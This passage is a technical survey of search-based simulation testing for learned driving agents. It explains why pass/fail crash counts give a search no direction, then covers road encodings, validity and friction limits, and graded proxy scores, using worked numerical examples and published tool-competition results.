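# Searching for simulated roads that make learned driving agents fail

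## Why a crash count gives a search no direction

Search-based road testing looks for weaknesses in automated driving software before the software is used on real roads. A search program proposes a road shape, a simulator builds the road, the software tries to drive along it, and the program uses the outcome to choose the next shape. The software being tested, called the driving agent, is a learned controller that turns camera images, or state readings such as speed and position, into steering and speed. The program looks for failures, which are drives where the agent crashes or leaves its lane by more than a set amount on a road that a competent driver could have followed.

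There are endless possible road shapes and each drive takes time, so a good search should move from easy roads towards harder ones. But a crash count records only whether the agent failed, not how close it came. Suppose the agent stays in its lane with half a metre to spare on one road and a centimetre to spare on another. Both roads score zero crashes, so the search can't use the score to choose which one to bend further. A total over a hundred roads also leaves out these margins, because each road adds only a zero or a one.

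### From a list of points to a verdict

Much of the published work on road shape uses a set-up from a tool competition at the workshop on Search-Based and Fuzz Testing (SBFT). *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) describes an edition in which six road generators competed to force two agents out of their lane. Each generator outputs a sequence of points on a flat 200 m by 200 m map. The test framework joins the points with cubic splines (smooth curves built from third-degree pieces) and uses the first and last points as the start and target. It rejects any road that crosses itself, turns too sharply or runs off the map, and counts the rest as valid. The simulator, BeamNG.tech, then builds each valid road as two lanes across a grass field on a sunny day, and the agent has to reach the target without leaving the right-hand lane.

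The framework records a failure when the fraction of the car outside the lane exceeds a set tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.5, more than half the car must be out. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) describes this out-of-bounds test as one of the most common criteria in the field. Other testers count collisions or estimate the time left before one, which makes more sense when the simulation includes objects the car could hit.

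One of the two agents in the competition, BeamNG.AI, comes with the simulator and follows rules. It plans its path from the geometry of the whole road, which it has before it starts. The other, Dave-2, is a neural network that computes a steering angle from each camera image. The organisers gave BeamNG.AI a speed limit of 70 km/h and a tolerance of 0.85, and Dave-2 a limit of 25 km/h and a tolerance of 0.1. In three hours the winning generator, CRAG, found an average of 43.3 failures of BeamNG.AI and 6.0 of Dave-2. The speeds and tolerances differ too much to rank the agents by these numbers, but even the best tool found few failures of the learned agent. Much of the evidence in this field concerns BeamNG.AI, which is not a learned agent, so those results may not hold for a network that steers by camera.

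The effort a search takes is measured in simulator runs, each of which is one drive along one road. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (Peltomäki and Porres, 2024) puts a typical run in BeamNG.tech at 30 to 40 seconds, so roughly 300 runs fit in three hours. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026), which varies traffic but not road shape, reports tens of seconds to several minutes per run in detailed simulators.

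All of these are closed-loop tests, in which the agent's actions move the car and so change the next image or reading the agent receives. In an open-loop test, the agent's actions have no effect on its next input. For example, an engineer might replay recorded camera images to a network and compare its steering with a human driver's, but the next image will be the same however badly the network steers. Such a test is easy to run, but it cannot show a car drifting out of its lane. It would miss this kind of failure in Dave-2, which the organisers trained on images from a car that a script held to the middle of the lane, discarding every image in which the car had left the lane. Dave-2's steering is probably least reliable once the car has strayed, and the car strays only if Dave-2's own errors can move it.

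The loop also means that a bend's difficulty depends on the road before it. Güllü, Shah and Pfahl (2025), in *An LSTM-based Test Selection Method for Self-Driving Cars*, looked for features that separated passing from failing roads in 10,000 drives by BeamNG.AI, this time with a top speed of 120 km/h. Counts of turns, average angles and turning radii did not separate them. A sharp bend near the start was often harmless because the car had not yet gathered speed, while a gentle one after a long straight could cause a failure. In a pair of bends, the first sometimes slowed the car enough for it to take the second safely.

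### The problem as mathematics

Write the road parameters, the numbers that the search may change, as a list θ = (θ₁, …, θ_d). Peltomäki and Porres, for example, describe a road by five, seven or nine curvature values, each between −0.07 and 0.07. Let Θ be the set of lists that give a valid road. They treat the whole system under test as a deterministic function: put in a road, get back the record of one drive. The failure value is then

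F(θ) = 1 if the drive on road θ fails, and F(θ) = 0 if it does not,

and the task is to

maximise F(θ) over all θ in Θ.

(Real simulators do not always repeat themselves, as Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues (2025), in *ICST Tool Competition 2025*, warn. Where they do not, F is a probability and a single run is one draw from it.)

The standard way to maximize a function is to compute its slope and step uphill. Suppose the agent passes on a road with some margin, and a small enough change to the road changes the drive only slightly. Then the agent also passes on every road close by, so F equals 0 throughout that neighbourhood and its derivative with respect to every parameter is zero. The derivative is also zero around a road on which the agent fails with some margin, because F equals 1 throughout. F changes only at the border between passing and failing, where the derivative does not exist.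 The border is normally a thin surface with no volume, so a road picked at random has no chance of landing on it, and the derivative at that road will be zero.

In an invented example, a car holds 15 m/s through a single bend of curvature k, which is one divided by the radius in metres. The lane is 3.5 m wide and the car 2.0 m, which leaves 0.75 m on each side when the car is centred. The car's cross-track error, its sideways distance from the centre line it should follow, peaks at 30k metres. The car fails as soon as its side reaches the lane line, so failure begins where 30k = 0.75, at k = 0.025, a radius of 40 m.

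| Curvature k | Radius | Peak cross-track error | Failure value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 100 m | 0.30 m | 0 |
| 0.020 | 50 m | 0.60 m | 0 |
| 0.025 | 40 m | 0.75 m | 1 |
| 0.030 | 33 m | 0.90 m | 1 |

Suppose a search has tried k = 0.010 and k = 0.020, and F is zero for both. The second bend pushed the car twice as far from its line and used up most of the margin, but the estimated slope of F is (0 − 0)/0.010 = 0, which gives the search no reason to try a tighter bend rather than a gentler one. At the threshold the estimate has the opposite problem, growing without limit as the gap between the two bends shrinks. Comparing k = 0.025 with a bend gentler by 0.001 gives a slope of 1,000, and comparing it with a bend gentler by 0.0001 gives 10,000. Among failing roads the slope is zero again, because F is the same at k = 0.030 as at k = 0.025.

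The lack of direction hardly matters when a road has only one parameter. A tester who has one passing bend and one failing bend can keep halving the interval between them, and five runs starting from 0.010 and 0.030 would locate the threshold to within 0.001. Real roads have more parameters, and halving does not work for them. Ten settings for each of nine curvature values make a billion roads.

Random sampling avoids the grid, but it takes many runs when failures are rare. On one benchmark, a simplified car that follows a road without lanes, Peltomäki and Porres chose the failure threshold to make failures hard to find by random sampling. Fewer than one in five sets of 300 random roads contained a failure, so fewer than about one road in 1,300 fails. At 35 seconds a run, finding the first failure would take more than twelve hours on average.

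### Where the jumps come from

The most obvious jump is the failure test. In the one-bend example, peak cross-track error rises smoothly with curvature, but the 0.75 m threshold turns it into a step. The position of the step depends partly on the tolerance chosen. With Dave-2's tolerance of 0.1, the car could hang 0.2 m over the line, and failure would begin at k ≈ 0.032.

Ending the drive early also causes jumps in measures that look graded. In the set-up that Güllü and colleagues describe, the simulation stops as soon as the car breaks the tolerance or reaches the finish. If 300 m of straight road follows the bend in the example, the car completes both at a curvature just below 0.025, but at 0.025 the drive ends in the bend. Distance driven, total time and average cross-track error therefore all jump between those two roads.

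Collisions introduce discontinuities into the physics. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, trace most discontinuities in physical systems to contact and geometry. In one of their examples, a ball strikes a pivoting bar, and the goal is to transfer as much angular momentum as possible. Following the slope uphill increases the transfer until the ball misses the bar altogether. Similarly, a car that clears a guard-rail post and a car that clips it can have almost the same path up to that instant and very different paths afterwards. The competition's roads have only grass beside them, which removes this source of discontinuities.

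Camera images also introduce jumps. A renderer without edge smoothing gives each pixel the colour of whichever surface covers the pixel's centre. If a lane marking shifts slightly sideways, most pixels keep their colour while a few flip from white to grey. The image therefore changes in tiny steps, and so can the steering angle computed from it. One flipped pixel seldom matters much, but in a closed loop a small difference in steering alters every later image.

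The agent may also switch between two manoeuvres. Güllü and colleagues noticed that when the target was very close to the start, BeamNG.AI occasionally reversed towards it or swerved as it set off, instead of following the road. The simulator marked these drives as passes, and the researchers left them out of their test suite. BeamNG.AI is rule-based, but a learned agent that chooses between, say, braking for a bend and cutting the corner could have a similar switching point.

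### Three ways to lack a derivative

People often call an objective like F "non-differentiable" and leave it there. The word covers several problems with different remedies.

A function can be continuous and still have kinks. On a road with two bends, peak cross-track error is the larger of two values, and as the road changes, the peak can move from one bend to the other. The slope changes abruptly at that point but is usable on either side, and most slope-following methods can handle this. F, however, is discontinuous. It jumps, and it is flat away from the jump, so a search has no slope to follow. In a closed simulator, the objective may be smooth but its derivative unavailable. The quantity 30k has a slope of 30 everywhere, but a tester who gets back only the record of a drive has to estimate that slope from a second run. For a road with nine parameters, one such estimate takes ten runs,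 or about six minutes at 35 seconds each.

A differentiable simulator, whose physics code also yields exact derivatives, would remove the problem of access, but the crash count would still jump. Suh and colleagues analyze the simplest case, a step from 0 to 1 with random noise added to the input. The average outcome has a nonzero slope, but the exact derivative is zero at every sampled point, so the derivatives also average to zero. Because every sample gives the same value, this wrong estimate looks precise. Some simulators replace the jump with a short, steep ramp, but this has limited benefit because nearly all samples still fall on the flat parts.

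Testers can work around the jump in several ways. They can replace F with a proxy, a hand-written graded score such as the smallest margin to the lane line, or average the objective over small random changes to the road to give it a slope. Gradient-free search uses the scores of roads already tried instead of derivatives. A surrogate, a model trained on past drives, can predict outcomes without running the simulator. These methods can be combined. In their traffic tests, Sorokin and colleagues use a continuous score to steer an evolutionary search and a yes-or-no test to decide which scenarios count as failures.

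### The worst road, many failing roads, or a failure rate

"Find failures" can mean at least three things, and a search that suits one of them may do badly at another.

A search for the worst road needs a graded quantity from the start, because F equals 1 for every failing road and so cannot rank them. The result also depends heavily on which roads count as valid. In the one-bend example, the worst bend is the tightest one allowed. If the curvature limit were 0.07 per metre, the search would return a bend with a radius of 14 m. Taking that bend at 15 m/s requires a friction coefficient of about 1.6, according to the formula in *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2022), so we would learn little about the agent from a failure there.

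Many different failing roads are usually more useful than one to a developer repairing the agent, because they help to locate the cause. Peltomäki and Porres distinguish this from the usual task of finding a single failure, and ask for a generator that samples evenly from all failing roads. They point out that a generator that kept returning the same failing road would succeed at the usual task but be useless for this one. Biagiola and Klikovits (2024), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2024*, report that the generator OptAngle averaged 167.2 failures of BeamNG.AI per run, against 48.8 for AmbieGenVAE and 41.2 for CRAG, but had the lowest combined diversity score, at 0.20 against 0.30 and 0.29. The organisers also grouped all the failures into clusters by road shape and driving behaviour. OptAngle's failures reached 15% of those clusters on average, against 26% for AmbieGenVAE and 24% for CRAG.

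A regulator or an insurer would more likely ask how often the agent fails on ordinary roads. Answering that requires averaging F over a representative sample of the roads people drive, and a search for failures is designed to produce an unrepresentative one. Published failure shares are therefore easy to misread. BeamNG.AI failed on 3,853 of the 10,000 roads that Güllü and colleagues kept, and picking tests at random in the 2025 competition gave a failing share of about 38%, but in both cases the roads came from generators built to provoke failures. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues chose equal numbers of failing and passing drives, so their 50% share isn't an estimate of the failure rate either. If one ordinary bend in a thousand is tighter than 40 m, the car in the example fails on one ordinary bend in a thousand, however many failing roads a search has collected.

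## Describing a road in numbers and keeping it drivable

The bend in the example needed only one number, its curvature. A longer road needs a list of numbers, which can be written in several ways, called encodings. The choice of encoding matters because a search works by making small changes to the list. A small change bends a short stretch of road in one encoding but moves half the road a long way in another.

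### Control points

*Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) describes a road by control points, positions on the map that shape a smooth curve. Its starting roads have ten control points, each 25 m from the one before in a random direction. The curve is a Catmull-Rom spline, a chain of cubic pieces. Each piece joins two neighbouring control points and also depends on the point before them and the point after them. The first and last control points therefore influence the curve but do not lie on it. In *Two is Better Than One* (2023), for example, a road with nine control points passes through seven of them.

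Moving one control point changes at most four pieces of the spline. If the points lie 25 m apart on a straight line and the search pushes one of them 5 m sideways, only the 100 m of road around that point changes. For points spaced h apart and a sideways push of δ, the curvature at the displaced point of a standard, evenly timed spline is 5δ/h², which here is 0.04 per metre. The straight road now has a bend with a radius of 25 m, and the car in the example already fails at 40 m. The curvature also jumps from about 0.016 to 0.032 per metre at each neighbouring control point, because this kind of spline keeps the road's direction continuous but not its curvature.

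Bézier curves spread a change more widely. A cubic Bézier curve has four control points, P₀ to P₃, and runs from the first to the last as t goes from 0 to 1:

B(t) = (1−t)³P₀ + 3(1−t)²t P₁ + 3(1−t)t² P₂ + t³P₃.

All four weights are positive between the ends, so moving either middle point shifts the whole curve except its two ends. If P₁ moves by 4 m, the curve moves by 1.5 m at t = 0.5 and still by 11 cm at t = 0.9. *Automatic Generation of Challenging Road Networks for ALKS Testing* (2021), which builds roads from Bézier curves, describes this influence as global. A search therefore cannot sharpen the last bend of such a curve without also disturbing the first. *Automatic Map Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2022) uses cubic pieces and computes the two middle points of each piece from the headings at its ends. Pieces with the same heading where they meet join without a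 corner, and moving a middle point changes only its own piece.

A road can also be described by directions and lengths instead of positions. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a road with five segments as five angles and five lengths, then runs a Catmull-Rom spline through the resulting points. Each angle is relative to the horizontal axis of the map, not to the previous segment. Turning a 20 m segment by 10 degrees therefore moves all later segments by 3.5 m without changing their direction.

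### A list of curvatures

Frenetic, a road generator that entered the 2021 tool competition, describes a road as a list of curvatures (Group MMM, *Frenetic algorithm excels at SBST Competition!*). Researchers call this the Frenet form, after a set of axes that moves along a curve. *Diversity-guided Search Exploration for Self-driving Cars Test Generation through Frenet Space Encoding* (Blattner, Birchler and colleagues, 2024) pairs curvature with torsion, which measures how far a curve departs from a plane. A flat road has no torsion. Its curvature at every distance, its start point and its initial heading are therefore enough to fix its course (*Generation of Complex Road Networks Using a Simplified Logical Description*, 2020).

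Each segment in the list gives the next point on the road. For a segment of length s and curvature κ that starts with heading ψ, the next point is a distance s away in the direction ψ + κs/2, the heading halfway along the segment. The next segment starts with heading ψ + κs. The table shows the results for five 10 m segments, starting at (0, 0) and heading along the x-axis. Positive curvature turns left, and headings are in radians.

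| Segment | Curvature | Heading halfway | End point (m) | Heading at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | (10.0, 0.0) | 0 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.1 | (20.0, 1.0) | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.3 | (29.5, 4.0) | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.4 | (38.7, 7.8) | 0.4 |
| 5 | −0.02 | 0.3 | (48.3, 10.8) | 0.2 |

(The straight step is slightly longer than the true distance between the ends of an arc, but here the difference is under 2 cm per segment.)

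Raising the first curvature from 0 to 0.01 increases every later heading by 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) and moves the end of the road by 4.5 m. The same increase in the last curvature moves the end by only 0.5 m. On a longer road, a point 200 m straight ahead of the altered segment would move by 20 m.

This looks drastic on a map but may make little difference to the drive. Every later bend keeps its shape, and on a flat, featureless field the agent's later behaviour changes mainly because the car leaves the altered segment at a different speed or position. The swing matters more for validity, since the road may now leave the map or run into itself. A curvature list makes it easy to limit sharpness by setting a range for each number. Control points make it easier to keep the road on the map, but the curvature has to be calculated afterwards.

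It is hard to say which encoding finds more failures. *Analysis of Road Representations in Search-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) compared six of them in BeamNG.tech because the effect of the choice was unclear. In *Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study*, Moghadam, Borg and colleagues (2022) found that a genetic algorithm working on control points triggered about as many failures as Frenetic, which also uses a genetic algorithm. The two tools also differ in other ways, so the similar counts don't show the effect of the encoding alone.

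### Building blocks and whole networks

A single road with no junctions tests only a narrow range of driving. *ROADGEN* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) assembles larger layouts from eight types of component: straight, curve, lane switch, fork, T-intersection, intersection, U-shaped road and roundabout. Varying the lane count and markings gives 242 templates. The program fills in each template's length, lane width, start point and direction. A curve also needs four Bézier control points. The program then attaches components to the open ends of the layout, favouring the templates it has used least and skipping any component that would overlap the area already covered.

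A search over such layouts has to handle both continuous changes, such as lengthening a curve by a metre, and discrete ones, such as replacing a curve with a roundabout. Each component also starts where the previous one ends, so an early change can move or block the later ones, as it can in a curvature list.

Yang and colleagues sampled about 200 layouts at each of five sizes and compiled them into 3D scenes. The share that compiled fell from 96% with four components to 92% with eight, and the researchers traced the failures to excessive curvature in some U-shaped roads. Every compiled scene ran in simulation with Apollo, an open-source driving system.

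*RoadWeaver* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generates a whole road network with a learned model. It trains the model on about 58,000 samples of OpenStreetMap data from 144 cities, with each sample covering roughly 2 km by 2 km. The model first produces a skeleton of main roads. A growth procedure then adds local roads, and a final stage lays out the lanes and links them at junctions. Eleven numbers control the skeleton. Six describe its style, and five describe properties such as road density and how closely the layout follows a grid. None of these numbers sets the shape of a particular bend, so a search would have to edit the finished map to tighten one curve.

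The lanes connect well. Lane ends that should meet are 0.24 m apart on average, compared with 4.80 m for RoadGen. Li and colleagues loaded 100 maps into a simulator called Tactics2D without a failure, and its route planner found a path in 98.7% of 1,000 attempts. But a planner needs only connected lanes, so these figures don't measure whether a car could take the bends at speed.

### Which roads are fair

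Like the competition, Riccio and Tonella reject roads that leave the map or cross themselves, and they also require the start and end to differ. Moghadam and colleagues, who use the same spline encoding, also exclude turns so sharp that they force the car into the opposite lane. The first three rules depend only on the road's shape, but a limit on sharpness should also account for speed. A short calculation gives such a limit.

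A car of mass m that rounds a bend of radius R at speed v needs a sideways force of mv²/R. On a flat road the tyres can supply at most μmg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.81 m/s². Setting the two equal cancels the mass and gives the highest possible speed:

v = √(μgR), or, for a given speed, k = μg/v².

With μ = 0.7, a reasonable value for dry asphalt, the limit at 15 m/s is k = 0.7 × 9.81/225 ≈ 0.0305, a radius of about 33 m. On a tighter bend, no steering could keep the car in its lane at that speed, so a failure there shouldn't count against the agent. The example car starts to fail at k = 0.025, so its fair failures lie between 0.025 and 0.0305. The width of this range depends heavily on the assumed friction. With μ = 0.9, the upper limit rises to 0.039. With μ = 0.5, it falls to 0.022, below the point where the car starts to fail, so there are no fair failures.

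The calculation also assumes that the car can't slow down. At a radius of 25 m the highest possible speed is 13.1 m/s, and a car travelling at 15 m/s can slow to that speed in about 4 m of full braking. If the agent controls its own speed and has room to brake, this bend is a fair test. A rule based on a fixed 15 m/s would discard the road, along with any evidence that the agent fails to slow down for bends.

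A limit on curvature is also not enough by itself. If a car travelling at 15 m/s went from a straight directly onto an arc of curvature 0.03, its sideways acceleration would have to jump instantly from zero to 6.75 m/s². *Generation of Complex Road Networks Using a Simplified Logical Description* requires continuous curvature for this reason. It connects each straight and arc with a spiral, along which curvature changes steadily.

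Design standards are much stricter than the friction limit. Riccio and Tonella used an American highway guideline that recommends a radius of at least 47 feet (14.3 m) at 15 mph (6.7 m/s), the speed in their simulations. On a flat road, a car needs a friction coefficient of only 0.32 to take that curve at that speed. Applying the same 0.32 to the example at 15 m/s would put the limit at k = 0.014, well below the curvature at which the agent first fails, so none of its failures would count as fair.

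The guideline had a large effect on Riccio and Tonella's results. They searched for pairs of similar roads where the agent passed on one and failed on the other, and tested two versions of a camera-based network. Only 1 of the 142 failing roads they found for the well-trained version met the guideline, compared with 56 of 229 for a version trained on a single wavy road. They conclude that the better agent misbehaves only in extreme cases. The comparison between the two agents is convincing, but the extreme roads can still be drivable. On the better agent's failing roads that didn't meet the guideline, the tightest radius averaged 37.4 feet (11.4 m). Driving a curve that tight at 15 mph requires a friction coefficient of about 0.40, which dry asphalt can supply.

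### What to do with an invalid road

Checking a road's shape takes far less computation than running the simulator, so generators usually do it first. The simplest way to handle an invalid road is to discard it and try again. Riccio and Tonella redraw a random change until it produces a valid road. Moghadam and colleagues also combine pairs of roads by cutting each at a random control point and swapping the tails. If five attempts don't produce two valid roads, they keep the original pair. They found that the combined roads were very likely to be either invalid or similar to the originals, so they relied more on random changes to single roads.

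Rejecting invalid roads is safe, but it adds jumps of its own to the score. In the example, the cross-track error is 30 × k metres, so a search that tries to increase it will move towards the sharpest bend allowed. At k = 0.0305 the error is 0.915 m, and one step further there is no score. A search that estimates a slope by comparing roads on either side of the limit will have a score for only one of them. The rule against self-crossing has a similar effect. A winding road may be valid when two of its stretches nearly touch, but become invalid when the gap is slightly smaller, even though the drive would have been almost the same. Rejection can also split the set of valid roads into separate regions. Moving a loop from one side of another stretch to the other in small steps may require passing through roads that cross themselves.

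Repair keeps an invalid road but alters it until it passes. *AdaFrenetic at the SBST 2022 Tool Competition* (2022) describes an extension of Frenetic that adjusts road points to reduce the number of invalid tests. Some repairs are harmless, such as sliding a whole road sideways to fit the map. Others erase changes the search has just made. If a repair cuts every curvature above 0.0305 back to 0.0305, then proposals of 0.032 and 0.036 produce the same road and the same score, so the score again gives the search no direction. Shrinking a road to fit the map can make a valid road invalid. Scaling it to 80% of its size multiplies every curvature by 1.25, so a bend of 0.025 becomes one of 0.031 and breaks the friction limit. Recording the repaired road in place of the proposed one helps, because each score is then at least matched to the road that produced it.

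A penalty lowers the score by an amount that grows with the violation. For example, the search might maximise 30k minus c times the amount by which the curvature k exceeds the limit of 0.0305. With c = 20, the score still rises by 10 for each unit of curvature past the limit, so the search keeps going, while with c = 60 it falls by 30 and the search turns back. The penalty gives the score a slope on both sides of the limit, but scoring invalid roads uses up simulator runs on failures that won't count, and a road that crosses itself may not give a meaningful drive. Testers can avoid this by giving invalid roads only a penalty and not running them, although the score may then jump at the border between valid and invalid roads.

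Where possible, it is better to choose road parameters that can't break the rule. Becker, Geller and Eckstein (2022), in *Road Network Variation Based on HD Map Analysis*, let one parameter depend on others. For a road made of a spiral, an arc and another spiral, the total turn is the arc's curvature k times the arc's length, plus half of k times the length of each spiral. If the road must turn 90 degrees and each spiral is 20 m long, the arc must be 42.8 m long at k = 0.025 and 32.4 m long at k = 0.03. If the program adjusts the arc's length automatically, the search can tighten the bend without rotating the rest of the road, though the rest still shifts a little.

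### Roads that nobody would build

A road can pass all these checks and still be unlike anything an engineer would design. A driver can follow a long string of alternating bends at the friction limit, for example, but few people will ever encounter one. Failures on such roads may reveal little about how the agent would behave on a public road.

The most direct way to keep generated roads realistic is to start from real ones. *A GIS Data Realistic Road Generation Approach for Traffic Simulation* (2021) fits Bézier curves to the lines that represent roads in map data. The resulting roads follow the mapped lines and have the continuous curvature required in road engineering. A search still has to change these roads, though, and a mapped road bent far enough is no longer a real one. Design standards also help, as the highway guideline did for Riccio and Tonella, but they exclude existing roads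 that don't meet them.

Becker and colleagues take their parameter ranges from detailed map data. They extracted 1,379 crossroads and 5,131 T-junctions in Berlin and measured properties such as lane width, the angle between roads and the curvature of turning lanes. The mean lane width was 3.66 m, close to the 3.5 m in German regulations. Some turning lanes appeared to have curvatures above 0.5 per metre, a radius of less than 2 m, which the researchers attribute to calculating curvature from too few map points. Limits taken from map data therefore need checking, because using the largest measured curvature would let a search include bends too tight for any ordinary car. Lane widths also cluster at exactly 3.5 m, which may partly come from a default value for lanes that nobody measured.

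Keeping each parameter within a realistic range doesn't guarantee a realistic road, because ordinary bends can form an unusual sequence. RoadWeaver's model could in principle learn which layouts go together, but the measures that Li and colleagues report cover connections and network structure, not whether the sequence of bends resembles real roads. Ranges that are too strict can also exclude failures. If a tester in the one-bend example allowed only radii above 50 m because nearly all the mapped bends were that gentle, the search would never find the failures that begin at 40 m.

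## Replacing the crash count with a graded score

The search still gets only a pass or a fail from each run, however the tester encodes the road. The usual remedy is a proxy, a hand-written score that changes even where the verdict stays the same. In the one-bend example, the bends of curvature 0.010 and 0.020 both pass, but peak cross-track error rises from 0.30 m to 0.60 m between them. That is a slope of 0.30/0.010 = 30, so the search should tighten the bend. The error must rise another 0.15 m to reach the failure threshold, which the slope predicts will take another 0.15/30 = 0.005 of curvature, and the third run, at 0.025, fails. The estimate is exact only because the example makes error proportional to curvature, but even a rough slope would have shown that the bend should be tighter.

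### The common proxies

If e(t) is the cross-track error at time t, peak cross-track error is

max over t of |e(t)|.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* uses this score for lane keeping and counts a drive as a failure when the peak exceeds a set distance. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022), which examines neural-network steering in the driving simulator CARLA, computes the error from waypoints along the path the car should follow. The error is the distance from one waypoint to the car, multiplied by the sine of the angle between the line to the car and the line to the next waypoint. A car 5 m from the waypoint at an angle of 6.9 degrees is therefore 0.60 m off the path. The waypoints need to be close together. If they are 10 m apart on a bend of 40 m radius, the straight line between them runs up to 0.31 m inside the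 centre line, so a perfectly centred car can appear to be 0.31 m off.

Cross-track error follows a single point on the car and ignores its heading, whereas the distance to the lane edge accounts for the whole body. *Motion Planning for Connected Automated Vehicles at Occluded Intersections With Infrastructure Sensors* (2021) measures the distance from each corner of the car to the lane boundary on its side, positive inside the lane and negative outside, and keeps the smallest of the four. The proxy is the lowest such value during the drive. In 15 automated merging manoeuvres at a test junction, it was usually between 20 and 40 cm, but fell to about 10 cm on one run.

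The tool competition measures the share of the car's body outside the lane, and the highest value during the drive can also serve as a score.

These three scores can lead to different judgements of the same two drives. Suppose, for example, that a car 4.5 m long and 2.0 m wide drives twice in a 3.5 m lane. On the first drive it runs parallel to the road, 0.70 m off centre, and stays 5 cm inside the line. On the second it is 0.60 m off centre but points 10 degrees towards the edge, so a front corner is 23 cm over the line. The first drive is worse by cross-track error, and the second is worse by distance to the edge. Less than 2% of the car is outside the lane on the second drive, so both drives pass if the tolerance for the share outside is 0.1.

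Moghadam and colleagues search for roads that minimise half the lane width minus the car's greatest distance from the lane centre, but the competition's framework judges failure by the share of the car's body outside the lane. Their score reaches zero when the centre of the car is on the lane line. If the car is parallel to the road, half its body is then outside, so a score of zero marks the border of failure only when the tolerance, the share allowed outside, is 0.5.

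Time to collision is the gap to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 12 m from a barrier and approaching it at 8 m/s has 1.5 s left. The competition's roads have no obstacles, but a tester can similarly divide the car's distance to the lane edge by its sideways speed. A car 0.30 m inside the edge and drifting outwards at 0.5 m/s will cross it in 0.6 s, while a car 0.10 m inside and running parallel to the edge will never cross it. Infinite times are awkward for a search, so it is easier to use the reciprocal, which is 1.67 per second for the drifting car and zero for the parallel one.

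Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller (2019), in *Fitness Functions for Testing Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems*, make a point about traffic tests that carries over to roads. The smallest gap between two cars is a poor score on its own, because a gap that is ample at low speed may be dangerous at high speed. They subtract the required safe distance at every moment and take the minimum of what is left:

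f = min over t of (d(t) − d_safe(t)).

A negative value means that the car broke the safe distance, and its size is how much the car broke it by. Subtracting the failure limit from a lane-keeping score also makes zero the border between passing and failing.

Signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time, extends this idea to more complicated rules. Every requirement has a robustness, a signed margin that is positive if the drive kept the rule and negative if it broke it. For a single limit, the robustness is the distance to the limit. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, "always" takes the smallest margin over time, and "eventually" takes the largest. Peltomäki, Spencer and Porres (2022), in *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks for Online Test Generation for Cyber Physical Systems*, write the lane-keeping requirement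 as "the share outside is always at most b". Its robustness is b minus the peak share. With their limit of 0.95, a drive that peaks at 0.26 has a robustness of 0.69, and one that peaks at 0.99 has −0.04.

The sign of the robustness shows whether the car broke the written rule, which may be stricter than the failure test. *Learning Performance Graphs from Demonstrations via Task-Based Evaluations* (2022) requires a car to stay within 0.3 m of the lane centre, although a large car centred in an American highway lane has about 0.76 m of clearance on each side. A car that strays 0.31 m from the centre breaks this rule while its side is still 0.45 m from the edge of the lane.

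Combined rules also need common units. Suppose the rule is "always keep the share outside below 0.95, and eventually come within 5 m of the target". A car that halts 40 m short has a margin of 5 − 40 = −35 on the second part, while the margin on the first part can never fall below −0.05. The combined score is the smaller of the two margins, so the search will favor roads where the car stops, and lane departures will have almost no effect on it. Dividing each margin by a typical value for that quantity reduces the problem.

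### Where the scores are flat

The table applies three proxies to the one-bend example, treating the car as parallel to the road.

| Curvature k | Peak cross-track error | Smallest distance to edge | Peak share outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.30 m | 0.45 m | 0 |
| 0.020 | 0.60 m | 0.15 m | 0 |
| 0.025 | 0.75 m | 0 m | 0 |
| 0.030 | 0.90 m | −0.15 m | 0.075 |

The share of the car outside the lane is zero until the car crosses the edge, so among roads that keep the car in its lane, it guides the search no better than the crash count. It also stays at 1 once the whole car is out. How much this matters depends on the agent. On random roads without a speed limit, Peltomäki and colleagues recorded a mean peak share of about 0.25 for BeamNG.AI, so the car crossed the line on many of those roads and the score could guide the search. The score is less useful for a slow, careful agent. In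 the 2024 competition, two of the three tools tested by Biagiola and Klikovits made Dave-2 fail on only about one road in a hundred, at a tolerance of 0.10. The share therefore stayed below a tenth on nearly every road and was probably zero on many of them.

The score used by WOGAN, a tool that trains a neural network to propose roads, changed between competitions. *WOGAN at the SBST 2022 CPS Tool Competition* (2022) describes a score based only on the peak share of the car outside the lane. *WOGAN at the SBFT 2023 Tool Competition* (2023) combines that share with distance from the centre of the lane. The simplest way to combine them is to add the peak error in metres to the share outside. For the four bends in the table, this gives 0.30, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.975, so the score rises with the error on both sides of the line.

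A margin can also extend the useful range of a score. *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (Rahimi and Alahi, 2024) penalises each point on a predicted path by max(φ + m, 0), where φ is the distance beyond the edge of the drivable area (negative inside it) and m is a margin. The paper uses this penalty to train trajectory prediction models, but a road search could use the same formula. The penalty is zero throughout the drivable area when m = 0, but starts to rise half a metre before the edge when m = 0.5.

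*Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025) analysed 7,029 program branches in ordinary software and found that flat stretches in the score also made searching for bugs harder, while more varied scores made it easier. Hauer and colleagues warn that if every unsuitable scenario gets the same score, a search will do no better than picking scenarios at random.

A score can also combine its measurements badly. *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) includes a score that multiplies the car's distance from the lane centre by the angle between the car and the lane, so a car driving parallel to the lane scores zero however far off centre it is. *SafePlanner* (2026) uses a weighted sum of distance to other vehicles, distance from the lane centre and heading angle. A sum doesn't fall to zero just because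 one term does, but a large heading angle alone can give a road a high score.

### Smoothing the formula

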